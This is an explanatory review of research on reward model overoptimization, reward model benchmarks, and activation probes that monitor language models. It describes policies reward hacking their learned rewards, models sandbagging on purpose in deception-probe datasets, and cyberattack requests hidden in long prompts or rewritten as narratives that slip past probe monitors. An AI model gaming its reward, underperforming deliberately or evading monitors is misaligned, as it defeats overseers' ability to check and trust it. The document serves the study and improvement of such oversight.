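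Ackermann and colleagues used the full weights only in a toy problem, in which the policy chose points on a plane and the reward model was a network with four hidden units. With these weights, three rounds brought the policy close to the best possible reward, while ordinary training stalled. Under Shimodaira's theory, reweighting should help a model like this one, which was too small to fit the whole reward function.

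For language models, they generated about 278,000 pairs of responses and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model both to label the pairs and to provide the gold reward. The table shows how often the policy's response had a higher gold reward than a reference response. Results in the first row are averages of three runs, and the rest come from single runs.

| Task and policy | Starting policy | Standard reinforcement learning | Their method, three stages |
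|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains were large for summaries and small for chatbots. The largest gain, for Pythia 2.8B, was partly due to a poor baseline, since direct preference optimization reached 64.8% on the same task. With GPT-4.1 nano instead of the gold reward model as both labeller and judge, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The method took about 19% more computing time than standard training.

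However, importance weighting probably did not cause most of the improvement. The researchers capped the weights at 10 and then raised them to the power 0.001, so no comparison could have a weight above 1.0023. Even a pair of responses that had become e¹⁰⁰ times less probable would have a weight of about 0.90. The second reward model therefore learned from almost the same weighted data as the first.

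Two further experiments support the same conclusion. In the first, which ran each variant once, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate to 67.5%, about eight of the 12 points gained by the full method. The second experiment tested powers of up to 0.03, which weight the data much more strongly. Win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear trend, compared with 64.4% for standard training.

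Ackermann and colleagues did not retrain the reward model with equal weights, which would have been the most useful control. A second reward model may help because its random errors differ from the first one's, so the policy can no longer exploit the same mistakes. The results are therefore good evidence for the whole procedure, but weak evidence that reweighting can replace new labels.

### When the old and new cases hardly overlap

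If the two distributions have almost nothing in common, a developer can instead try to make the reward model ignore the differences between them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) does this using labelled cases from one domain and unlabelled cases from another. A critic network learns to identify which domain a case came from using the reward model's internal representations. The reward model is trained to make the domains harder to distinguish while also learning to predict the preferences in the labelled domain.

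The adjustment worked well for small changes. A reward model trained on English posts ranked answers in Korean, Thai and Chinese with an average accuracy of 66.1%, up from 62.1% without the adjustment. In many cases, the adjusted model did about as well as one trained on labels in the target language.

The method recovered much less when the task became harder. For a reward model trained on short fragments of argument and tested on long student essays, it raised the correlation between scores and true grades from 0.516 to 0.577. Training on labeled essays gave 0.857, and two simpler methods without essay labels reached 0.567. Making two sets of cases look alike does not ensure that the good cases in one set line up with the good cases in the other. Wu and Choudhury did not test the shift that optimization causes, but an optimized policy that has found a new kind of response presents a similar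 difficulty.

### Collecting new comparisons in rounds

Collecting new comparisons avoids the need for reweighting. In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare the latest policy's responses, and developers train a new reward model before optimizing the policy again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, and the researchers repeated most experiments with eight random seeds.

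They tested three ways of handling comparisons from earlier rounds: discarding them, keeping them all, or sampling from every round to keep the total at its original size. In the main test, they restarted the policy from its original state each round, so that only the reward model carried information forward.

In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at those distances under all three approaches. Some overoptimization remained in every case, and the gains were small after the third round.

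Keeping all the comparisons gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But it also gave the reward model four times as much data in the fourth round as in the first, and Gao and colleagues had already shown that more data reduces overoptimization. Wolf and colleagues did not test a reward model trained on four rounds' worth of comparisons from the starting policy alone, so the advantage may come mostly from having more data.

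The approach that discarded old data gives clearer evidence that the source of the comparisons matters. Its reward model had no more data in the fourth round than in the first, but the fourth-round comparisons came from an optimized policy, and the collapse beyond 200 nats disappeared. Sampling the same amount of data from all four rounds worked slightly better, so the older comparisons were still somewhat useful.

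The researchers also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores. The two became more alike over the rounds, but in every round they diverged again when the policy moved far enough. This comparison can miss errors, because two reward models can produce the same distribution of scores while giving the high scores to different responses.

New data did not always fix a policy that was already overoptimized. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy instead of restarting, its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, and its responses had become less varied. Starting from a blend of earlier policies helped on average but did not fix the most severely overoptimized runs.

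Repeated rounds are also not guaranteed to converge. Each new reward model leads to a new policy, which produces different comparisons. Wolf and colleagues note that a known proof of convergence requires small changes in the reward model to cause only small changes in the policy's output, and reinforcement learning generally does not meet this condition.

### Comparing the optimized policy with a reference policy

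Annotators can also compare responses from different policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* trains a policy on a hand-written reward function, then has annotators choose the better of two runs, one from that policy and one from a separate reference policy. The method uses these choices to train a correction, which it adds to the original reward. It then trains a new policy on the corrected reward and repeats the process.

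In the traffic simulation, the proxy ranks a blocked ramp above ordinary driving, but a person prefers the reverse. Either raising the reward for ordinary driving or lowering the reward for blocking could correct this. The training objective favours lowering the reward for blocking, on the assumption that most harmful errors are overestimates. It also discourages any correction where the original proxy already ranked the two runs correctly. Both effects weaken over the rounds, in case the assumption is wrong.

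The researchers tested the method on traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato-watering tasks like those described earlier, using simulated preferences and three random seeds. After the first round of comparisons, no competing method significantly outperformed it in any task. In every task except traffic, it significantly outperformed each competitor in at least one round. It matched or outperformed the competitors even when the reference policy acted randomly, so the reference policy does not need to be good.

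One competing method also added a correction to the proxy, but it used only runs of the current policy and chose the pairs on which its predictions were most uncertain. It did worse, and training it with the new objective closed the gap only in the traffic task. A likely reason is that if the ramp is blocked in both runs, a person's choice between them reveals little about whether blocking is worse than merging. Runs of the current policy show which behaviour the proxy rewards, but the correction also needs examples of the alternative.

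The paper proves that if the policy stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free preferences of a particular kind and comparisons between all the runs that either policy can produce, which is far more than real annotators would supply.

### When a learned reward has to train a new policy

A reward model updated with fresh data throughout training may still work poorly for training a new policy. After Gleave and colleagues found similar failures with AIRL, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in simple simulations in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a policy and a reward model together, using simulated preferences between short stretches of the policy's behaviour. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch.

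In the Half-Cheetah running task, McKinney and colleagues trained the original policy for between 1 million and 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. Longer training improved the original policy but worsened the new policies trained with the resulting reward model. The comparisons came from the original policy as it learned, so longer training produced data that consisted mostly of successful running. They suggest that the reward model became too specialized in successful running to guide a new policy, which begins by moving at random. This explanation is tentative because they did not find the same trend in a small grid world.

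Another experiment used a grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in one of them. The original policy spent most of its time in that room, so the reward model had few comparisons involving the other room and sometimes scored places in it very highly. Some new policies went to the other room and earned almost nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original, probably because the five models rarely made the same error in the same place.

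These failures matter less to a developer who needs only the finished policy and can discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues argue that such a method really learns a policy, and that a learned reward function should be able to train other policies too. The repaired rewards were better at this and reliably trained new policies with different random seeds, but training for longer on the repaired glucose reward eventually made the results worse.

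### Dividing a labelling budget

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 new labels, 900 on the current policy and 100 on a mixture of early, weak and unusual policies. The labels are then at least as useful for testing as 900 fresh cases from the current policy and 100 from the mixture, because the developer can always use each group separately. Any overlap between the groups makes the labels more useful. If all 1,000 came from the current policy, they could be almost useless for testing on the mixture.

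In training, how much keeping other data harms a reward model depends on how flexible the model is. A model that can fit both the current policy's responses and the other data loses little by learning from both. If it can't fit both, it has to compromise, and giving extra weight to the current policy's responses may help. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, keeping every comparison worked well even with a small reward model, which suggests that the compromise did little harm there.

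Comparisons from the best policies do not necessarily stay useful the longest. A newly initialized policy behaves in ways that a finished one no longer does, and a stronger optimizer may find behaviour that neither has shown. Developers can easily collect examples of early behaviour by saving policies throughout training, but they need other methods, such as adversarial search, to look for behaviour that none of the saved policies has shown.

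## Which reward model test sets predict the trained policy

The surest way to choose between reward models is to train a policy on each and compare the results, but this takes a lot of compute. Most developers rely on a fixed test set in which each prompt comes with responses labelled as better or worse. The best known is RewardBench, released in 2024, which has nearly 3,000 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning, each with one good and one bad response. A reward model's score is its pairwise accuracy, meaning how often it rates the good response higher. Several groups have since optimized policies against many reward models and checked which test scores predicted how well the policies performed.

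### How well accuracy predicts the outcome

Wen and colleagues used each of their ten reward models in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench. They then divided the gain in gold reward from optimizing against the proxy by the gain from optimizing against the gold reward directly. A ratio of 1 means that both gains were equal. They optimized an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with both best-of-n and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm.

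The rank correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy therefore helped predict the outcome, but reward models with similar accuracy often led to very different policies. The 90 combinations also all come from the same ten reward models, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent ones would.

If only the regressional Goodhart effect were at work, with normally distributed rewards and noise, accuracy alone would determine what share of the proxy's gain is real. Wen and colleagues calculated this relationship numerically, but it also has a short formula:

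real share = sin²(180° × (accuracy − ½)).

A reward model with 75% accuracy should then turn half of its proxy gain into real gain, and one with 90% accuracy about nine-tenths. The measured best-of-n results included clear exceptions. With one gold reward, optimization led to almost no decline, but with another, the gold reward fell for nearly every proxy at similar accuracy, so something besides the number of errors evidently mattered.

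### Whose responses to test on

A test did not consistently predict better when its responses came from the policy that the developer was about to train. Wen and colleagues checked this by rebuilding the test set with responses from one model at a time. Responses from the policy itself, a Llama 3 model, gave a correlation of 0.64 for best-of-n, which was worse than the original test set, and 0.65 for PPO, which was slightly better. Responses from three other models gave 0.68 to 0.70 for best-of-n and 0.53 to 0.60 for PPO. These figures have a margin of about 0.04.

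Razin and colleagues found that the source of the responses can matter a great deal. They trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, varying the share of training prompts paired with the policy's own responses from 0% to 100%. The remaining prompts were paired with other models' responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The reward model trained only on the policy's responses correctly ordered 66.0% of pairs from the policy and 63.0% of pairs from UltraFeedback. The one trained only on UltraFeedback scored 58.7% and 76.2%. The second reward model would therefore score 13 points higher on a test set of other models' responses. Yet they found that reward models like the second trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

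The two results are probably compatible. Wen and colleagues' reward models differed only in how many random labelling errors their training data contained, so one that did better on one model's responses would usually do better on another's too. Razin and colleagues' reward models were trained on different kinds of response. Public reward models from different developers also differ in this way, so a developer choosing among them has more reason to test on the policy's own responses.

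Wen and colleagues took these responses from the policy before optimization. Their result therefore counts against a special role for the starting policy's distribution, but not against one for the post-optimization distribution.

### Errors among the best responses

The quality of the responses in a test set affected how well it predicted the outcome more than their source did. Wen and colleagues generated many responses to each prompt, ranked them by gold reward, and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy best predicted the outcome of best-of-n when the test paired middling responses with poor ones, and the outcome of PPO when it paired top responses with middling ones. They attribute this to PPO optimizing harder, so that the policy produces responses near the top of the ranking, where the proxy then has to be accurate.

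Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a formula that shows how large this effect can be. Let a response's true quality be its percentile among the starting policy's responses, from 0 to 1, and suppose the proxy rearranges these percentiles. Let q(u) be the true quality of the response to which the proxy gives score u. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the average true quality of the optimized policy's responses is

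∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)].

The exponential gives most of the weight to responses with high proxy scores. Suppose one reward model reverses the order of the top half of responses and another reverses the bottom half. Each misorders only the pairs that fall entirely within its reversed half, so both are 75% accurate. With β = 0.1, which moves the policy by 1.3 nats, a perfect reward model raises the average response from the 50th percentile to the 90th. Reversing the bottom half barely changes this result, but reversing the top half lowers it to the 60th percentile.

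Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on scoring rubrics. They had a language model refine each rubric by finding what distinguished two responses, then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with the refined rubrics. Using two responses from a stronger model instead of two from a weaker one raised the policy's win rate from 22.4% to 26.5% on medical questions and from 39.1% to 42.2% on finance questions.

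However, a test set made only of responses with high gold reward would leave out exploits, which are poor responses that the proxy scores highly. This is a serious gap because the weight in the formula depends on the proxy's score, not on true quality.

### Building pairs that reveal overoptimization

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 ways of building a test set for mathematics, using 14 public reward models. They first measured how badly each reward model failed under optimization. They applied best-of-n with n up to 1,024, then fitted one curve to the proxy reward and another to the true result as the policy moved away from its starting point. Their measure, γ, is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true-result curve, so it is zero if the curves coincide. They mainly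 used the share of correct answers as the true result, so those figures did not depend on a synthetic gold reward.

γ is a form of post-optimization test, because it grades the responses that the reward model selects. It explained more than 70% of the variation in the results of PPO training. But it required over 500,000 responses for each reward model, so the researchers looked for a small test set that would predict it. The table shows the share of the variation in γ that accuracy explained under six of the designs, for a policy specialized in mathematics.

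| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Variation in γ explained |
|---|---|---|
| One by a person | One by GPT-4 without preference training | 3% |
| One by a person | One from varied models | 25% |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One by GPT-4 without preference training | 18% |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from varied models | 82% |
| Three styles of one GPT-4o solution | Three styles of one GPT-4o solution | 41% |
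| Three from varied models | Three from varied models | 94% |

The first row is RewardBench's design for mathematics. Its main weakness is that correctness is confounded with length. The human solutions skip steps and average 219 tokens, while GPT-4's wrong solutions are much longer, so a reward model can score well just by preferring short answers. When GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions step by step, their average length rose to 407 tokens and one small reward model's score fell sharply, which suggests that it had been relying on length. A large gap in length remained until the researchers also replaced GPT-4's wrong solutions.

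Variety among the wrong solutions helped by itself. Accuracy explained 82% of the variation when the wrong solutions came from several models, compared with 50% or 68% when they all came from one, depending on which model it was. Rewriting the same solution in different styles added much less variety than using different models.

The test design that best predicted γ explained close to 90% of its variation but only 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another design explained over 83% of the variation in PPO results. Kim and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law and advise against designing a test solely to match γ. They suggest that strict accuracy, which gives credit only if the correct solutions outscore every wrong one, suits best-of-n better than PPO, because PPO depends more on a stable signal than on an exact ranking. But they ran PPO with at most ten reward models,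 so the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations with PPO results are wide, roughly 0.50 to 0.97 for the first design and 0.66 to 0.98 for the second, and the difference between the designs could easily be due to chance.

The results support broad coverage of solutions written by real models. The successful designs sampled correct and incorrect solutions from a range of these models, which was enough to predict much of what a compute-intensive test after optimization would have found. They did not cover all possible text or use the optimized policy's outputs.

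### New prompts and shared lineage

Most reward model test sets reuse prompts from the benchmarks that developers later use to evaluate trained policies, which can make a test look more predictive than it is. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) therefore built *RewardBench 2*, a successor to RewardBench in which about 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. They also checked for overlap with 20 common benchmarks. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

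RewardBench 2 tested its predictions by having 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from the same 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, on tasks that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores and their average results on these tasks was 0.87, partly because the reward models varied widely in quality.

Scores were much less useful for predicting PPO results. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 with 17 reward models. Low scores were somewhat predictive of poor results, but suitable reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, which probably contributed to this similarity. A reward model that caused a collapse late in training would look as good as one that did not, if both reached the same peak.

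Some reward models with top scores did badly because they did not suit the policy. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages, even if both descended from the same base model. For example, Tulu 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct both started from the Llama 3.1 base model, but reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct worked poorly for training Tulu 3. Performance also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of using the published reward model directly.

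Other studies also find that the choice of prompts matters. In Wen and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, reward model accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with results on mathematics, while accuracy on the other categories correlated at 0.24 to 0.34. This pattern did not appear with PPO, perhaps because training on one category affects the others. But predictions of PPO results became steadily worse as the researchers replaced more of the test prompts with paraphrases or new prompts of the same type.

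*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports a larger effect for culturally specific questions. Across 17 reward models used in reinforcement learning, accuracy on a test set about cultural knowledge explained over 60% of the variation in the policies' results, compared with under 10% for a general multilingual test set. But a test set that matches the subject can still predict poorly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, and its rankings correlated at only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. The two alternatives it was compared with did worse.

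### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Razin and colleagues show that the order of the scores matters, and so does the size of the differences between them. Suppose a policy gives two responses a probability of ½ each, and the reward model correctly scores the first one higher. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards the first response with a strength of p(1 − p) times the difference between the scores, where p is that response's current probability. If the scores differ by 1, the push is 0.25. If they differ by 0.01, it is 0.0025, and the policy barely changes, although the reward model's accuracy is 100% in both cases.

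Multiplying every score by 100 would solve the problem in this example, but it would not help a reward model that gives widely different scores to other models' responses and nearly the same score to everything this policy writes. Razin and colleagues therefore put their reward models on a common scale and measured the variance of each one's scores over the policy's own responses. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount has a lower bound proportional to variance^(−1/3), so a thousandfold fall in variance raises the bound tenfold.

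The main experiment included a version of the gold reward with its scores squeezed together but their ranking unchanged. A policy trained on this perfectly accurate reward improved more slowly than policies trained on some reward models that ordered only about two-thirds of its responses correctly. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of these proxies even worked better than training on the unmodified gold reward. With longer training, the gold reward achieved by policies trained on the proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

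After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores, 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy, and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation should not be taken as typical, because the comparison covered only six reward models and one was the squeezed version, which the researchers had designed to be accurate and slow.

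Reward variance depends on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one language model to another. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. This may be one reason test scores predict the results of best-of-n better than those of PPO.

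Two reward models can also reach the same verdicts for different reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B scored within one point of each other on three test sets, including RewardBench 2. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward kept rising.

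The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro compare each written explanation with a reference explanation. On one test set, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. In their example, a reward model rightly picks a sympathetic reply to an upset user, but only because the reply uses bullet points. It will be wrong once a policy learns to add bullet points to bad replies, so its explanation is evidence of how it will judge replies outside the test set.

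Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues studied, ordinary accuracy correlated with the trained policy's performance at 0.22 to 0.38, while a stricter score that also required a sound reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this difference comes from one model, RRM-32B. For the other six, the published figures give correlations of about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter score on the same test set. Accuracy worked fairly well among the reward models that did not fail, but it did not predict RRM-32B's failure, which a developer would most want to predict.

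### How test results age

A test set can also become outdated as language models improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to judge which of two solutions to a problem was correct. They divided the models that wrote the solutions into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of competition-level mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained one correct and one incorrect solution from the same model.

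Judges trained on the weaker group's solutions were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the stronger group's solutions, in all nine combinations of judge and training method. Judges trained on the stronger group's solutions did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on the same test. Stronger models' mistakes being harder to spot may contribute to the drop but cannot fully explain it. Training on the stronger group's solutions also had little effect on accuracy on the weaker group's solutions, with changes from −3.3 to +2.1 points.

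In almost every case, accuracy was even lower on unseen questions than on new solutions to questions seen in training, by an average of about 5 points and by as much as 10. A developer who updates the responses in a test set but keeps questions the judge has already seen will therefore still overestimate the judge's accuracy.

Singh and colleagues did not train policies with these judges, so they do not show how much a drop of a few points matters in training. The shift they studied is also milder than the one optimization causes. The newer models were better at mathematics in general, whereas optimization moves a policy's responses toward whatever its judge rewards.

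### Mathematics, synthetic rewards and human votes

These experiments are easier in mathematics because a program can check the answers. Kim and colleagues could easily collect clearly right and clearly wrong solutions from many models. For a request such as advice on a family quarrel, most responses are neither right nor wrong, and people may disagree about which is better. When the researchers applied their design to other subjects, using nine reward models and best-of-16, it predicted coding results better than either RewardBench or RM-Bench, another common test set. For safety, its rank correlation with the results was above 0.6, but the linear relationship was not statistically significant.

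The results of Wen and colleagues and of Razin and colleagues have a different limitation, because both teams used a reward model as the gold reward. Wen and colleagues trained all their reward models, including the gold ones, from the same Llama 3 model, so the models are especially likely to share blind spots. They also flipped labels at random, which produces scattered errors, while real annotators have consistent biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A policy can exploit a consistent bias more easily, so accuracy may predict results less well in practice than it did in their experiment.

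Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, judged policies by 12,190 human votes instead of synthetic rewards. They used nine leading reward models to choose training data for direct preference optimization, then released the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous responses. The reward models' accuracy on earlier votes from the same site best predicted the policies' ranking, with a correlation of 0.77. This test closely matched deployment in both its prompts and its standard of judgement.

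RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the same outcome. The researchers had chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, so their scores differed little, and those differences may have reflected tuning to the test more than real quality.

A reward model's results in its weaker categories predicted the trained policy's performance slightly better than its average did. When Frick and colleagues scored each reward model by its results near the bottom of its range across categories such as coding and mathematics, the correlation rose to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit weakness in any one area. This supports reporting results by group, as recommended in the case for broad coverage, but the evidence is weak. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers picked the best from many measures. They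 also trained the policies with direct preference optimization, which uses a fixed set of responses, so the experiment provides little evidence about the heavier optimization that PPO can apply.

None of these studies built a test set from the outputs of policies optimized against other reward models and compared its predictions with those of the broader sets. That comparison would show whether one reward model's exploits help predict another's, or whether each new reward model has to be tested after a policy has been optimized against it.

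## How training and test data change the verdict on probes

Developers rarely optimize a language model against a probe, so the main threat to a probe's accuracy is the difference between the conversations it was built from and the conversations it monitors. Some probes have looked excellent in one test and useless in another because of this difference.

### What a probe learns from its labels

The simplest probes are linear. For each token, the language model's activations at one layer form a list of numbers x, and a probe computes w·x + b, then averages the results over all the tokens. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that labelled positive examples, such as deceptive responses, score high and negative ones score low. The developer then chooses a threshold, and the probe flags anything that scores above it.

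Researchers often judge a probe's scores without setting a threshold, using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negative examples higher than positive ones.

The labels do not specify which feature of the examples the probe should use. Suppose a probe's score is P + 2A, where P is 1 if a response is deceptive and A is 1 if it has a chatty style. If every deceptive response in the dataset is chatty and no honest one is, deceptive responses score 3 and honest ones score 0, so the AUROC is 1, even on held-out examples. In another dataset, where all the honest responses and none of the deceptive ones are chatty, deceptive responses score 1 and honest ones score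 2. The AUROC is then 0, even though deception still raises the score, because a chatty style raises it more.

Real probes have shown similar faults. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes for the truth of a statement failed on simple changes such as negation. The probes may have relied on something that merely correlated with truth in their training data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a 37.9% drop in performance when probes for language proficiency were tested on new collections of learners' writing, and attributes the drop to features such as the topic and language of the text.

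### Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 3,200 prompts, nearly all of them short. The prompts included attack requests, ordinary requests and hard benign cases, such as questions about how a past security breach happened. They also set the thresholds on short prompts, and the ordinary requests among these came from a different Google product and had nothing to do with coding.

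Four of the nine parts of the test data had no counterpart in the training data: ordinary long prompts, attacks in long prompts, known jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards) and attacks rewritten as narratives. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code. This difference from the training data is covariate shift, because surrounding a request with code does not change whether it asks for an attack.

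The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers prompted to classify the same requests.

| Classifier | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Narrative attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 9.4% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 35.5% |
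| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Highest-token probe | 1.1% | 9.5% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

On short prompts the five classifiers look much alike. On long prompts, one probe misses most attacks and another flags most innocent requests.

The way a probe combines its token scores can explain both failures. Suppose an attack contains 100 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens the average score is 2, but in a prompt of 900,000 tokens it is almost −1. An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens that seem relevant, but hundreds of thousands of irrelevant ones can still outweigh them.

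Taking the highest token scores instead of an average avoids this dilution but gives a long prompt more chances to cause a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens triggers an alarm 0.1% of the time and a prompt of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. As a compromise, the rolling-window probe averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest average.

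Adding long prompts to the training data fixed most of the attention probe's problem but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations were too large to fit in the processors' memory. The rolling-window probe did almost as well after training only on short prompts. However, the researchers designed it for a shift they already knew about, and it still missed 42.5% of the narrative attacks.

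The data used to choose a probe also mattered. For each design, Kramár and colleagues trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Another of the 100 would often have done much better on the test data, and the researchers suggest that a better mix of validation data might have helped them choose a better probe.

### How the weights set the ranking

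To rank the classifiers, Kramár and colleagues combined the nine error rates into one. The published results match the formula

error = (50 O + 2 H + 5 M) / 57,

where O is the average false positive rate on ordinary traffic, H is the average false positive rate on hard benign cases, and M is the average share of attacks missed. The next table recalculates the error from the same published rates with two other sets of weights. All figures are percentages, and the ratios give the weights on O, H and M in that order.

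| Classifier | O | H | M | Error, 50:2:5 | Error, 50:2:1 | Error, 1:1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 16.9 | 11.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 9.9 | 19.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 9.7 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.9 | 6.0 | 15.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 7.5 |
| Rolling-window probe | 1.0 | 9.1 | 16.5 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Attention probe | 0.2 | 6.7 | 35.9 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 14.2 |

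The best classifier changes with each set of weights. Reducing the weight on missed attacks from 5 to 1 lifts the ordinary attention probe from last place to second, even though it fails on long prompts. Swapping the weights on ordinary traffic and missed attacks, to 5:2:50, would lift another classifier from 15th under the published weights to first among all 16 in the study, despite its flagging 44% of ordinary long prompts.

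Kramár and colleagues initially gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many. Their appendix reports results with the original weights. The two Gemini models have no adjustable threshold, and their errors match the recalculated ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash falls from first place to eighth even though its error rates don't change.

The probes' results in the appendix differ from the recalculation because the researchers also reset the thresholds to suit the original weights. The rolling-window probe ranks last in the recalculated column but second in the appendix, because it raises fewer alarms there. Its miss rate for attacks in long prompts increases from 3.0% to 10.0%. The ordinary attention probe ranks third despite missing 92% of these attacks. The weights therefore affect the ranking through both the choice of threshold and the final score.

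A developer could derive the weights from an estimate of how common attacks are. If a share π of requests are attacks, the expected cost per request is

π × (cost of a miss) × (miss rate) + (1 − π) × (cost of a false alarm) × (false positive rate).

If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the published weights make a missed attack about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm on ordinary traffic. The original weights make it about 200 times as bad. Reasonable developers could choose either set of weights, so a ranking of classifiers should list each error rate separately.

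### Deception probes across datasets

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The datasets included roleplaying dialogues, a simulated trader that might lie about insider trading, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately answers questions badly.

In August 2026, an independent researcher reproduced the published figures from the released scores, then tried a similar method on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The researcher trained each probe on one of the three datasets. The average AUROC was about 0.9 on held-out examples from the same dataset, but 0.47 across the 30 tests on the other datasets, which is slightly worse than guessing.

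The probes trained on roleplaying did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs from 0.16 to 0.27. As in the example with the chatty style, they usually ranked honest responses above deceptive ones. Reversing their scores would give AUROCs of about 0.73 to 0.84, but a developer would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know to reverse them.

These results do not refute the original study. The models were much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter model and processed responses it had written, so their activations may reflect reading a deceptive response rather than producing one. The datasets also differ in format, since the roleplaying responses are free-form dialogue and the sandbagging responses answer multiple-choice questions.

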